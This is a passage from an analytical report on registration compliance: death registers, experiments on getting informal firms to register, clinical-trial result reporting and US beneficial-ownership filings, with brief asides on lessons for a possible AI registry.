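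For Colombia in 2014, R was 4.4, A 0.073, q 0.017 and K 0.63. The right-hand side is about 1.70, so C is e^1.70 / (1 + e^1.70), or roughly 84%. In the department of La Guajira, R was 2.0, q 0.045 and K 0.28, and the same calculation gives a C of 25%. Dividing R by C gives the implied true death rate, which is about 5 per 1,000 for Colombia and 8 for La Guajira.

The typical error was about two percentage points overall and five where completeness was between 30% and 80%. But those errors are measured against estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, because nobody knows the true number of deaths in most of these countries. *Comparative analysis of completeness of death registration, adult mortality and life expectancy* lists this dependence as a major limitation. For Peru in 2010–15, the Global Burden of Disease study estimated 620,000 deaths and the United Nations 855,000, so the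 same register would look 38% more complete against the first total than against the second. In Madagascar's capital, however, the equation agreed with two methods that use the ages of the population and of the dead. All three put completeness at 92% or 93%.

Completeness estimates are less reliable for small areas. For Ghana's North East region, Agyei-Asabere and colleagues report 60% completeness for men, 25% for women and 23% for both sexes combined. These figures can't all be right, because the combined figure must lie between the other two. They also report a national figure of 56% from other methods, but they applied those methods to deaths that households reported in the census, so it is weak evidence of how complete the register is.

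The equation is least reliable when adults die in unusual numbers while child mortality stays the same, as in an HIV epidemic or a war. Adair and Lopez left such cases out of their data. Suppose that a new disease killing adults raised registered deaths in Colombia by 25%, from 4.4 to 5.5 per 1,000, while true completeness and the other inputs stayed the same. The equation would now give 90% completeness instead of 84%. Anyone who used it to correct the figures would conclude that deaths had risen by 17% rather than 25%, because the equation would count part of the rise as better registration.

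### What India could not count in the pandemic

India's government attributed 481,000 deaths in 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19. For the same period, WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. *All-cause excess mortality across 90 municipalities in Gujarat, India* cites both figures. Missed registrations don't explain some of the difference, because a family can register a death even if nobody tested for the virus.

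The total number of registered deaths avoids that problem. It rose from 7.64 million in 2019 to 8.12 million in 2020 and 10.2 million in 2021, according to *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee, 2025). That is about 3.0 million more deaths over the two years than at the 2019 level, many times the official COVID-19 toll but well short of WHO's estimate.

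Those 3.0 million registrations correspond to 3.3 million deaths if India registers 92% of deaths, or 4.3 million if it registers the survey's 71%. Completeness may also have changed during the pandemic. Registered deaths rose by 690,000 between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, and officials attributed most of that rise to better registration. Some of the later increase was also due to better registration if that improvement continued, but the true toll was higher than these figures suggest if lockdowns kept families away from registry offices.

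*Estimates of pandemic excess mortality in India based on civil registration data* gives a central estimate of 3.8 million excess deaths from April 2020 to June 2021, with a range from 2.8 to 5.2 million. It identifies possible changes in registration as the most important source of uncertainty. The low and high estimates differ by 2.4 million deaths, about seven times the number of COVID-19 deaths India reported for 2021.

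The figures also came too late to guide the pandemic response, because the government released the 2021 count only in May 2025. Only 73 of WHO's 194 member states produced the full national data for 2020 and 2021 needed to calculate excess deaths, Adair and colleagues report. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

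### The very old in Japan and the United States

When a person's payments end at death, relatives may be better off if nobody registers the death. In July 2010, officials in Tokyo learned that Sogen Kato, supposedly the city's oldest man at 111, had been dead for about thirty years. His family had never reported his death and had kept collecting a pension in his name. Other local governments began to look for their oldest residents. *Missing centenarians cause angst in aging Japan* (Talmadge, 2010) describes officials in Kobe going from door to door.

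Japan has two population registers, one of residents and one of families. Local officials used the resident register and home visits to identify 584 missing centenarians. Pensions were still being paid to 77 (13%) of them. Officials later found 31 of the 77 alive, confirmed that one had died, and could not locate the other 45. So at most about 8% of the 584 were dead or missing while their pensions were still being paid.

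The family register had many more stale entries. CBS News' *More Than 230,000 Centenarians Missing in Japan* reports that the register listed 234,354 people aged 100 or more whose whereabouts were unknown, including 884 who would have been at least 150. Many had probably died in the Second World War or emigrated, but offices could not remove a name without proof of death. The government then told the offices to delete untraceable people aged 120 or over, according to the German broadcaster DW. The stale entries did not inflate Japan's life expectancy figures, because statisticians do not use the family register to calculate them.

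In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays public pensions, keeps a file of everyone it has given a Social Security number. After a man opened bank accounts with several numbers, two of them belonging to people born in 1886 and 1893, the SSA Office of the Inspector General audited the file. Its report, *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015), identified 6.5 million people aged 112 or over with no recorded death, when only 35 people of that age were known to be alive worldwide.

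The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) repeated the search with a lower age limit and found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death. SSA was paying about 44,000 of them, or 0.2%. Even that figure overstates the errors, because many of the 44,000 were presumably among the 86,000 centenarians the Census Bureau estimated were living in the country.

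Fraud by relatives therefore accounts for very few of the American entries. Most of these people probably died decades ago, before electronic reporting. Many had never drawn benefits, and some had Social Security numbers only so that a widow or child could claim benefits, as the broadcaster PBS explains. No payments ended when they died, so the agency had little reason to record their deaths.

The agency still has little reason to correct the entries. The auditors recommended that it use death records the government already held to close about 3 million of the 6.5 million entries, and find a method for the rest. The agency refused, arguing that the work would be costly, would risk marking living people as dead and would do little for its own programmes. It had earlier estimated that marking the oldest people as presumed dead would cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million, or roughly a dollar per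 entry.

This decision is reasonable from the agency's point of view, but other people bear the consequences. Banks and other federal agencies check names against a list of deaths drawn from the same file, and that list omits more than one in ten of the dead. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and self-employed people reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers that belonged to people aged 100 or more, and one of those numbers appeared on 405 wage reports.

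### Getting someone to report a loss

When a pensioner's family registers the death, the lasting cost (L in the earlier sum) is the lost pension, which can easily exceed anything the certificate brings. The Ghanaian health workers who fear an investigation face a similar loss, as do a doctor who reports a drug's side effects and a company that reports an AI incident. We should expect people to report such events less often than events that entitle them to something, even when the law and the form are the same.

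People need a separate incentive to close an entry, because their reason for opening it has usually gone by then. Requiring a burial permit gives them one for deaths, as long as the cemetery enforces the rule and the registrar tells the pension office. Entries can also be made to lapse. If a pension stops unless the recipient confirms each year that they are alive, relatives gain nothing by staying silent and would have to lie to keep the money. But some living people will fail to reply. In Japan, 31 of the 77 missing centenarians still drawing pensions were alive, and an automatic cut-off could have stopped their payments.

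## Businesses: field experiments on getting informal firms to register

A business can lose money by registering, just as a pensioner's family can by reporting a death. Once registered, the business may have to pay taxes, pension contributions and yearly fees. In many countries most firms are informal, meaning they trade without the registration the law requires. According to official figures cited in *Formalizing the Informal Sector in Ghana* (Asuming, Dzansi and Telli, 2025), the formal share of Ghana's businesses fell from 9.1% in 2014 to 7.7% in 2024, even though the government simplified registration in between.

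The best-known explanation of why firms stay informal is the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's. He argued in *The Other Path* (1989) that owners of informal firms want to register, but that slow and expensive procedures keep them out and hold their businesses back. He did not think the claim needed testing. "You have only to open the window or step into the street," he wrote (quoted in David McKenzie's *Was de Soto wrong?*, World Bank). Many governments followed his advice. *Small Firms' Formalization* (De Giorgi, Ploenzke and Rahman, 2015) counts 368 reforms in 149 countries between 2003 and 2012, a period in which the average time to start a business fell from 50 days to 30. Yet in many of these countries most firms stayed informal.

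Other economists think small firms stay unregistered because they would gain little from registering. In the sum from the first section, de Soto blames c, the one-off time and expense of registering, while his critics blame a small benefit B and large lasting obligations L. If de Soto is right, owners should register once doing so is quick and free. Since the late 2000s, researchers have tested this by randomly choosing which firms get help, money or a visit from an inspector.

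### Paying firms to register in Sri Lanka

In *The demand for, and consequences of, formalization among informal firms*, De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2012) tried to find out how much owners would have to be paid to register. Students went door to door in Colombo and Kandy and found 520 firms with one to 14 paid employees whose owners said they had not registered with the Divisional Secretariat, the local office that issues business certificates. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to a control group and four treatment groups of just over 100 each.

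All four treatment groups got a brochure on how and why to register. One group could also reclaim the registration fee, up to 1,000 rupees (about $9). The other three were offered 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 rupees to register, which was 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 times the median firm's monthly profit. The researchers round these to half a month's, one month's and two months' profit.

| Offer | Firms that registered | Effect among firms that received the offer |
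|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 2 | |
| Brochure and fee refund | 1 | none |
| Brochure and 10,000 or 20,000 rupees | 16 and 13 | 17–22% |
| Brochure and 40,000 rupees | 30 | 48% |

Before the trial, 61% of the owners told interviewers they would register if someone else paid the fixed cost. When someone did pay it, one of 104 firms registered.

The researchers then went back to the 29 firms that had turned down 40,000 rupees to register or had failed to complete the process. Fourteen had started registering and discovered that they needed permission from whoever owned their land, often the government or a temple. Six had needed more time or had misunderstood the offer, and one of these registered within an extra month. The remaining nine thought 40,000 rupees was too little to make registering worthwhile. When the researchers doubled the offer, two of the nine accepted.

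### The lasting cost behind the refusals

These answers make it possible to estimate what the owners expected registration to cost them. With a payment S, registering pays if

S + B + p × F > c + L

In Sri Lanka, p × F was close to zero, because fewer than 1% of the owners had paid a fine or bribe for being unregistered in the past year. Registering took a few days of errands and a fee of about 1,000 rupees. That leaves L − B, the lasting cost minus the benefit, as the owner sees them. Ignoring the value of the time, an owner who would refuse 20,000 rupees to register but accept 40,000 must put L − B between roughly 19,000 and 39,000 rupees.

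When offered 40,000 rupees, 30 firms registered and 29 did not, so the middle firm's net cost (L − B) was close to 39,000 rupees, or about a month and a half's profit. Excluding the 14 firms with land problems, two-thirds registered, and the middle firm's net cost was between 19,000 and 39,000 rupees.

The real tax bill was much smaller. Owners owed income tax only on profits above 300,000 rupees a year, which is exactly what the median firm earned, so it owed nothing. Hardly anyone knew this. When interviewers asked how much tax was due on an income of 100,000 rupees, 2% of the owners correctly answered zero. Among those who named a figure, the median guess was 2,000 rupees, and for an income of 400,000 it was 8,000. Both guesses amount to 2% of income, which for the median firm would be 6,000 rupees a year. If the owner expects to pay that every year and discounts the future at 20% a year,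 the present value is

L = 6,000 / 0.20 = 30,000 rupees

This falls within the range, though the close fit is partly luck. A discount rate of 10% would give 60,000 rupees, and about half the owners did not know what the tax was. Some also wrongly believed that registering would require them to pay into their workers' pension funds. Still, a modest and mistaken fear of tax is enough to explain why a refund of 1,000 rupees had no effect.

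### Free registration that leads to the tax office

Researchers elsewhere got similar results when they removed the fee but left the tax. *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?* (de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie, 2013) describes an experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, in which 331 firms received a brochure and another 328 were offered free registration. The offer also included a year of free accounting, worth about $1,800, because Brazilian law requires most formal firms with two or more employees to use an accountant. State officials expected 15% of the 328 firms to register, but only one took the offer.

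Firms that received the free offer were about three percentage points less likely than the control group to register in any form. The visitors had stressed the need for an accountant just as the government was widening a simpler category of registration that does not require one. The offer removed c and part of the first year's L, but owners would have had to pay for later years themselves.

The registration fee may also be a small part of c. In Ghana the fee is 120 cedis ($7.70), but owners who had used middlemen to register had paid them an average of 291 cedis on top of it. Asuming and colleagues divided 2,943 informal firms in two business districts of Greater Accra into a control group and three treatment groups. One group heard about the benefits of registering, and another got a fee waiver. For the third, an assistant visited the premises, filled in the form, took it to the registry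 and brought back the certificate, but the owner still paid the fee.

The help raised registration by 7.2 percentage points. Neither the waiver nor the talk had a significant effect once the researchers adjusted for the firms' characteristics. They re-interviewed only 69% of the owners, though the losses were similar in all groups. So de Soto was partly right about procedures, but more than nine in ten firms stayed unregistered even when most of the trouble was removed.

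Benin's government went furthest in trying to raise B. It had created a free registration for small traders that took one day. Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?*, divided 3,596 informal firms in Cotonou, the largest city, into a control group and three treatment groups. Every treated firm was assigned a visit from an adviser who explained the new status and helped with the paperwork. The second and third groups were also offered business training and help opening a bank account, and the third got an adviser to take their side in tax disputes.

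| Package | Extra firms registered after two years | Cost per extra registration |
|---|---|---|
| Visit and help with forms | 9.6 points | $1,237 |
| The same, with training and banking | 13.0 points | $2,217 |
| The same, with help in tax disputes | 16.3 points | $1,678 |

Only 2.3% of the control group registered. Late in the trial, interviewers gave half of that group leaflets about the free registration, but the leaflets had no effect. The results in the first row therefore depended on a trained adviser who argued for registering and helped with the forms.

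Tax revenue does not cover the cost of these registrations. The average firm earned $79 a month, and those that registered paid about $32 less tax than before, because the law exempted them for the first year. If the exemption ended and a firm that had never paid tax began paying 17% of its profits, the average among formal firms that paid, the government would collect about $161 a year. It would need nearly eight years to recover even the $1,237. Paying owners directly would probably cost less, since the smallest payment that worked in Sri Lanka was $88. However, a government that paid every newly registered firm would soon have many more applicants.

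### Registration without tax

Malawi keeps business registration and tax registration separate. A business registration certificate lets the owner open a business bank account and apply for government assistance, and it brings no taxes or yearly fees. Getting a tax number is a second step at a different office, and the two offices do not share their lists.

Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie could therefore offer the two separately in *How should the government bring small firms into the formal system?*, a study of 3,002 informal firms in Lilongwe and Blantyre. A team visited the treated firms, filled in the form, took the owner's photograph, paid the fee and delivered the certificate. One group of 745 firms got only this help. Another 293 were also offered a tax number, and 1,207 were also invited to a bank's information sessions. The control group had 757 firms.

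Of the firms offered only the certificate, 75% took it. Of the firms offered both the certificate and a tax number, 69% took the certificate and 4% took the tax number. In surveys over the next three years, the share of owners who reported having a certificate was 52 percentage points higher in the certificate-only group than in the control group. The difference is smaller than 75 points partly because some firms closed and some control firms registered on their own.

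The sum explains the contrast well. For the certificate, L was zero and the team had brought c close to zero, so even a slight benefit was enough. Many owners thought the certificate would make them a "real" business. With a tax number, an average firm would pay about $18 a month in tax and $7 for the monthly trip to the tax office. At a discount rate of 20%, those payments have a present value of $1,500, or eleven months' profit for the median firm. The authorities rarely pursued small firms that failed to file, so the expected cost was probably lower, but a cost far below $1,500 could still outweigh the benefits.

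Just mentioning tax may also have deterred some owners. When the visitors offered a tax number with the certificate, 58% of women took the certificate, compared with 76% of men. Women and men accepted at similar rates when tax did not come up.

Trials in other countries mostly fit the same pattern:

| Country | What registering involved | Help offered | Firms that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Certificate, no tax | Forms, delivery and fee | 75% accepted |
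| Malawi | Tax number | Forms and delivery | 4% accepted |
| Benin | Tax registration | Visit and help with forms | 9.6 points more than control |
| Ghana | Certificate and tax number together | Forms and delivery, owner pays fee | 7.2 points more than control |
| Sri Lanka | Certificate that makes the firm visible to the tax office | Brochure and fee refund | No effect |
| Brazil | Local, state and federal registration together | Brochure, no fee, free accountant | No increase |

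Ghana is the most useful comparison because the help there closely resembled Malawi's. When the Ghanaian researchers interviewed 24 owners, those who had refused to register most often cited fear of tax, even though the tax authority had not yet contacted any of the owners who had registered. Separating registration from tax may explain only part of the gap, because the countries differ in other ways and the Ghanaian owners paid the fee.

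Jaramillo (2013), *Is there demand for formality among informal firms?*, found that one in four firms in Peru accepted encouragement to get a municipal operating licence. This licence is also separate from national tax registration. Benhassine and colleagues put the Peruvian effect at 10% to 12%, perhaps because they subtracted firms that would have got a licence anyway. Lower fees do seem to matter for such licences. *Initial evaluation note* reports that the number issued rose by 394% after a reform in Lima, mainly because of a lower fee and a simpler process, although 63% of respondents saw no advantage in having one.

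Separation is not enough without practical help. In Bangladesh, a reform cut the time needed to register a company from 42 days to one, according to an abstract quoted in *Informal Economy Paper-of-the-Day (Bangladesh)* (2013). De Giorgi and Rahman (2013), in *SME Registration*, then sent people to explain the new procedure to owners face to face. The visits increased owners' knowledge of the procedure but did not increase registration. PEDL, a research programme on businesses in poor countries, gives the planned sample as about 5,600 firms, half of them in the treatment group, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

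The Malawian results are evidence against one of the most popular reforms de Soto inspired. In 115 countries, owners can register their company and obtain a tax number at a single "one-stop shop". This lowers c, but it also attaches L to the first step, so an owner who would have accepted a certificate alone may not register at all, leaving the government with neither the tax nor the entry. Malawi obtained names and addresses at $27 per registered firm, but no detectable extra tax. Legislators would face a similar trade-off with an AI registry if an entry automatically led to audits or fees.

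### Inspections and threats

Governments can also raise p × F, the expected fine. In Belo Horizonte, the researchers gave municipal inspectors a list of 577 firms to visit. Inspectors usually checked only whether a firm had a permit for its sign, but at these firms they also asked for the municipal licence. Owners without a licence had 30 to 45 days to get one before facing a fine and closure.

Putting a firm on the inspection list raised its chance of getting a municipal licence by 2 to 3 percentage points. The effect of an actual inspection must be larger, because many listed firms had closed or already had a licence, and others would have been inspected anyway. Listed firms were 13.5 percentage points more likely than control firms to report an inspection. Dividing a 3-point rise in licences by 0.135 gives an effect of about 22 points per inspection, and the researchers' estimates range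 from 21 to 27 points.

This calculation assumes that being on the list affected firms only by making a visit more likely. But 47% of control firms also reported a municipal inspection, probably in most cases the routine check of the sign. Many listed firms would have had that mild visit anyway, but got the tougher one instead. The calculation attributes their licences to the 13.5 points of additional visits, so it overstates the effect of each visit. A cruder estimate uses the inspectors' records, which show that they warned 269 firms that their licences were not in order. The trial produced 11 to 22 extra registrations, or 4% to 8% of the firms warned. That may be too low, because many owners were still applying when the inspectors last reported.

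The researchers concluded that inspections raise more in tax than they cost, estimating about $128 in inspection costs for each extra registration and at least $310 a year in tax from each firm. However, almost all the extra registrations were municipal licences, apparently for firms that already had some other registration, and inspections had no significant effect on tax registration, so it is unclear how much of that tax was new. The city pays the inspectors but gets only part of the revenue, which, as the World Bank notes, gives it less reason to inspect. Informal firms that inspectors had closed were open again by the follow-up survey.

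De Giorgi, Ploenzke and Rahman tested a threat from the tax authority. They set out to deliver an official letter to 817 of 2,700 unregistered firms in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The letter gave owners 30 days to get a tax number, which was free and available online, and warned of inspections and fines. Up to three months later, 3.1% of the treated firms could show a tax card, compared with 0.9% of the control group. The effect came entirely from firms with above-median revenue, where it was about five percentage points.

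The tax authority had visited only 1% of these firms before the trial, so owners had good reason to doubt that anyone would follow up. In both Dhaka and Belo Horizonte, firms whose neighbours had a visit were no more likely to register, so neither trial suggests that visiting a few firms will scare others nearby into registering.

### Ignorance, missing papers or a sound judgement

Many owners lacked information about registration. Among Sri Lankan firms with one to ten paid workers and no registration of any kind, only 23% of owners had ever considered registering, and most of the rest thought their firms were too small to have to. The duty applies to firms of every size, so at least 38% were in the recognition gap. In Ghana, 28% of unregistered owners thought that being listed with a local council or trade association was enough.

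But telling owners about the duty rarely led them to register. Some of the failed campaigns are weak evidence that information doesn't help, because they taught owners very little. The Brazilian brochure, for example, had no measurable effect on how many owners knew the fee or the tax rate. The Bangladeshi campaign is a fairer test, since owners did learn the procedure and still didn't register. Informing people can move them from the recognition gap to the filing gap without adding any entries to the register. A forecast that raises the share of cases recognised but holds the filing rate fixed will therefore probably be too optimistic.

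Missing papers prevented a smaller group of firms from registering at all. The 14 Sri Lankan firms with land problems were about a quarter of those offered 40,000 rupees, and more money would not have helped most of them. In Lima, a third of the firms that did not get a licence reported other regulatory problems, such as zoning. The experiments support this part of de Soto's argument best, though the obstacle was a particular document, which neither a faster office nor a lower fee would provide. In Benin, only 54% of informal owners had the required identity papers, but fewer than 1% gave this as a main reason for not registering, because most had not got far enough in the process for it to matter.

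Distrust of the state is harder to separate from fear of tax. A Ghanaian owner who says the government will "hunt" registered firms is expressing both. Sri Lankan owners who registered came to trust local government more, perhaps because the process was easier than they had feared. In Malawi registration had no effect on trust, and in Brazil the brochure and the free offer slightly reduced it.

Staying unregistered seems to have been a reasonable decision for most owners. Registration had no detectable effect on profits in Benin, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 30%. In Sri Lanka average monthly profits rose by about 13,700 rupees, compared with a control group average of 30,500, but nearly all of the gain came from a few firms. Two repair shops became official distributors for a parts manufacturer and could buy at wholesale prices. A sawmill could now put a forest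 service stamp on its receipts, which let customers carry timber across municipal boundaries. Its owner thought he had been losing a quarter of his sales to mills that had the stamp.

These owners had each run into a gatekeeper, but most small firms never do, or can get round it. Banks in Malawi require the certificate for a business account, but 57% of the Malawian owners already used a bank account, nearly always a personal one. Business accounts were still useful once owners understood them. The certificate alone did nothing for Malawian firms, while those that also got the bank's invitation had profits 15% higher than the control group's. Some of that gain may come from the training in keeping business and household money apart.

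### Registered firms that say they are not

The trials also showed how hard it is to tell whether a firm is registered. All 520 Sri Lankan owners had said that their firms were not, but when the researchers returned, they found that 136 already were, at least in some form. Some certificates named a relative who no longer ran the business, and others gave an old address. Stale entries like these make coverage look too low, because the firm and its entry both exist but no longer match.

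In Belo Horizonte, a survey company listed more than 10,000 firms and removed those it found in both of two official databases. Interviewers then visited 5,419 of the remaining firms, and 1,455 of those firms produced papers showing that they were formal. The company had probably missed many matches, and some of the 1,455 may have been in only one of the databases.

Owners' statements can overstate registration. In Dhaka, 13% of the control group said at the end of the trial that they had registered for tax, but only 0.9% could show the card. Some of the other 12% may still have been registered. In Malawi, many owners who had a certificate kept it at home, including some to whom the researchers' team had delivered one. A survey based on what owners say can therefore give a very different estimate of coverage from one based on documents seen, even for the same firms.

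### Very small firms and weak states

The firms in these trials were tiny. The median Sri Lankan firm had three paid employees, and the average firm in Benin had about one. Larger firms register much more often without help. In Sri Lankan towns and cities, 20% of businesses with no paid workers had registered with the Divisional Secretariat, compared with 68% of those with five.

The trials cannot show whether easier procedures lead people to start new formal firms, since every firm in them already existed. After Mexico cut the time for municipal registration from 30 days to two, two groups of economists found more formal firms, but they disagreed about whether these were mostly new businesses or existing informal ones that had registered. A trial with a few thousand firms also cannot show what would happen if nearly every firm registered. Customers and suppliers might then start requiring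 a certificate, which would raise B for firms that are still unregistered.

The percentages don't apply directly to companies that train or sell AI. A large developer can easily afford a registration fee, employs lawyers who read the rules, and is much easier for a regulator to find than a workshop in Dhaka. But size can make registration more or less likely. In Dhaka the larger firms were the ones that responded to the tax authority's letter, while in Sri Lanka owners who expected to grow to 15 or more workers were less willing to register when offered money, because stricter labour rules apply at that size.

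## Clinical trials and company owners: duties placed on organisations

Companies and universities register most of their clinical trials, but they often break the law that requires them to post the results. Drug companies have money and lawyers, so cost and ignorance are probably not their main obstacles. These resources also make them a better guide to AI developers than the small firms in the field experiments.

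### Registering a trial

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. The company, university or public body responsible for the trial is called its *sponsor*. Sponsors may publish successes but not failures, which makes treatments look better to doctors than they are. If every trial is registered from the start, outsiders can see which trials' results were never published.

In 1997 the US Congress required sponsors to register certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The duty covered only trials under an investigational new drug application, which a company generally needs before testing an unapproved drug on people. The National Library of Medicine opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. A 2007 law widened the duty and extended it to reporting results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*,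 sponsors must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the "primary completion date", when the last patient has the final check for the trial's main measurement.

The law does not cover observational studies, studies of behavioural treatments or phase 1 drug trials (usually small, early tests of safety). *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the law did not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register in July 2024. Sponsors had registered them anyway, and medical journals are a large part of the reason.

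In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members edit about a dozen leading journals, announced that those journals would not publish unregistered trials. Sponsors had to register any trial that began after July 1, 2005, before enrolling the first patient, and trials already under way by September 13, 2005.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the register before and after that deadline. The number of registered studies rose by 73% in less than five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, and registrations peaked in the weeks around September 13. The table covers the studies that tested a treatment.

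| Sponsor | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The number of companies with a trial on the register rose from 328 to 575, and by October they included all 20 of the largest drug companies. Company trials under an IND, the only ones the 1997 law could cover, increased from 2,010 to 3,516. Some of these additions were probably overdue, since Zarin and colleagues describe companies' compliance with that law as imperfect. Company trials without an IND increased from 77 to 1,348, although no law required anyone to register them. The journals also influenced sponsors abroad, and by October 59% of the universities and similar bodies on the register were outside the United States.

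These figures can't be used to work out what share of trials was registered, because nobody knew how many were under way. Part of the rise came from sponsors registering a backlog of older trials all at once. But the ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* reports more than 200 new trials a week in April 2007, up from an average of roughly 50 a week over the register's first five years. Scandals over the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had also put pressure on companies, but they do not explain why registrations peaked at the journals' deadline.

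More recent British figures do measure coverage. The Health Research Authority's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* puts registration at 94% for commercial trials and 84% for others, and at 98% for trials of medicines and 94% for others. The two pairs can hardly cover the same set of trials, so the figures are reliable only to within several percentage points.

### Posting the results

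Sponsors can face a large fine for failing to post trial results, but no journal enforces this duty. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 under a detailed federal rule that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, including late reports. They had posted no results for the other 1,523.

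Money and experience did help sponsors report on time. After adjustment for other trial features, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The sponsors with the most registered trials had odds 12 times those of sponsors with the fewest. US government agencies did worst, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time.

But Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, cite a full compliance rate of only 43.2% among 3,951 company trials. Overdue company trials were also more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Companies' missed deadlines may therefore be more often deliberate than those of others, though the same pattern would appear if firms had closed or abandoned a drug.

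The newest official figure is only slightly better. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States and enforces the law, found that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register, so sponsors had reported about 70%, on time or late. The FDA (2026) published this finding in April, after sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency did not say which period it examined, so the rise from 63.8% may only reflect a different set of trials.

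The fine can exceed $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, or about $1.6 million for each trial in breach, but found no record that it had collected anything. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. Columbia Gorge News reported that none had led to a fine. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the formal notices, and its penalty column was still empty in July. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex. The agency has also rejected a petition to start imposing fines, though Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that it agreed to make the preliminary warnings public.

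Yet sponsors take the warnings seriously. Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain the 57 warnings that the FDA had sent about missing results by April 2021. More than 90% of the recipients then reported their results, half of them within about three weeks. The study had no control group, and the FDA chooses which sponsors to warn, but three weeks is quick for organisations that had already missed a legal deadline. Almost 3,000 trials were missing results around April 2021, so the agency had warned very few of the sponsors at fault.

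Letters from people who cannot impose fines seem to have much less effect. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, contacted 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The comparison with FDA warnings is loose, because each warning concerned a particular trial and the campaign lasted only a few months. Still, it suggests that sponsors who received FDA warnings were responding more to the threat of a fine than to the reminder.

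The journals explain only part of the difference between registration and results reporting. Reporting results is also a greater burden on the sponsor, both at the time and afterwards, because it takes months of analysis and may be embarrassing, while registering means filling in a form.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) gives a better comparison, because the task is the same. It examined the trials behind FDA-approved drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 trials from before the 2007 law applied, and for all 41 trials that the law covered. Those 41 were subject to the same law and the same unused fine as other trials, but the FDA had just studied them to decide whether the company could sell the drug, and would easily notice missing results.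 However, 41 trials is a small sample, and the makers of successful drugs have less to hide.

Organisations therefore seem to respond much more to a refusal that they are certain to meet, or to a warning about a particular trial, than to a huge fine that nobody imposes. The journals' rule also benefits from its timing, because a sponsor has to register before it knows whether the treatment works, so failed trials go on the register along with successful ones. By the time results are due, the sponsor knows what it would be disclosing. But journals have no leverage over a sponsor that does not want to publish, and an AI developer may not need anything comparable to publication from anyone.

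### A duty that might not last

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 relied on penalties rather than a gatekeeper. To expose fraud and other crime, the Act required most companies to disclose their *beneficial owners*, the people who directly or indirectly own or control them (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). Companies had to send each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Those formed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days.

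FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to file beneficial ownership reports. A little over halfway through 2024, 2.7 million (8%) had filed, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2024). The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* (2024) puts the total at 6.5 million by early November. By early December it had reached about 9.5 million (29%), and companies were filing a million reports a week, according to PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*.

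On December 3, 2024, a federal judge in Texas suspended the law nationwide. About 23 million companies still had to file, and to meet the deadline four weeks later they would have needed to file more than five times as fast as before. Most of the shortfall therefore had causes other than the suspension. Older companies had little reason to hurry before December, and Nydia Velázquez, a member of Congress, had warned in the summer that many businesses did not know they had to file.

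The injunction added a reason to wait. If a duty has a chance q of surviving, the expected fine falls from p × F to q × p × F, while the cost of filing stays the same. Suppose filing costs $100, brings no benefit and avoids an expected fine of $300 if the law is certain to stand. A company that is sure the law will stand should file, but one that gives it a 30% chance should not, because its expected fine is only $90. Once a court has suspended the deadline, even a company that thinks the law will probably survive does better to wait, because it will save $100 if the law falls and can otherwise file before the new deadline.

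Many companies filed ownership reports even when they didn't have to. CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) reports nearly 4.5 million filings between December 3 and January 16. No company had to file for most of that period, although an appeals court revived the duty for a few days in late December. Some owners may have filed in case the duty returned at short notice.

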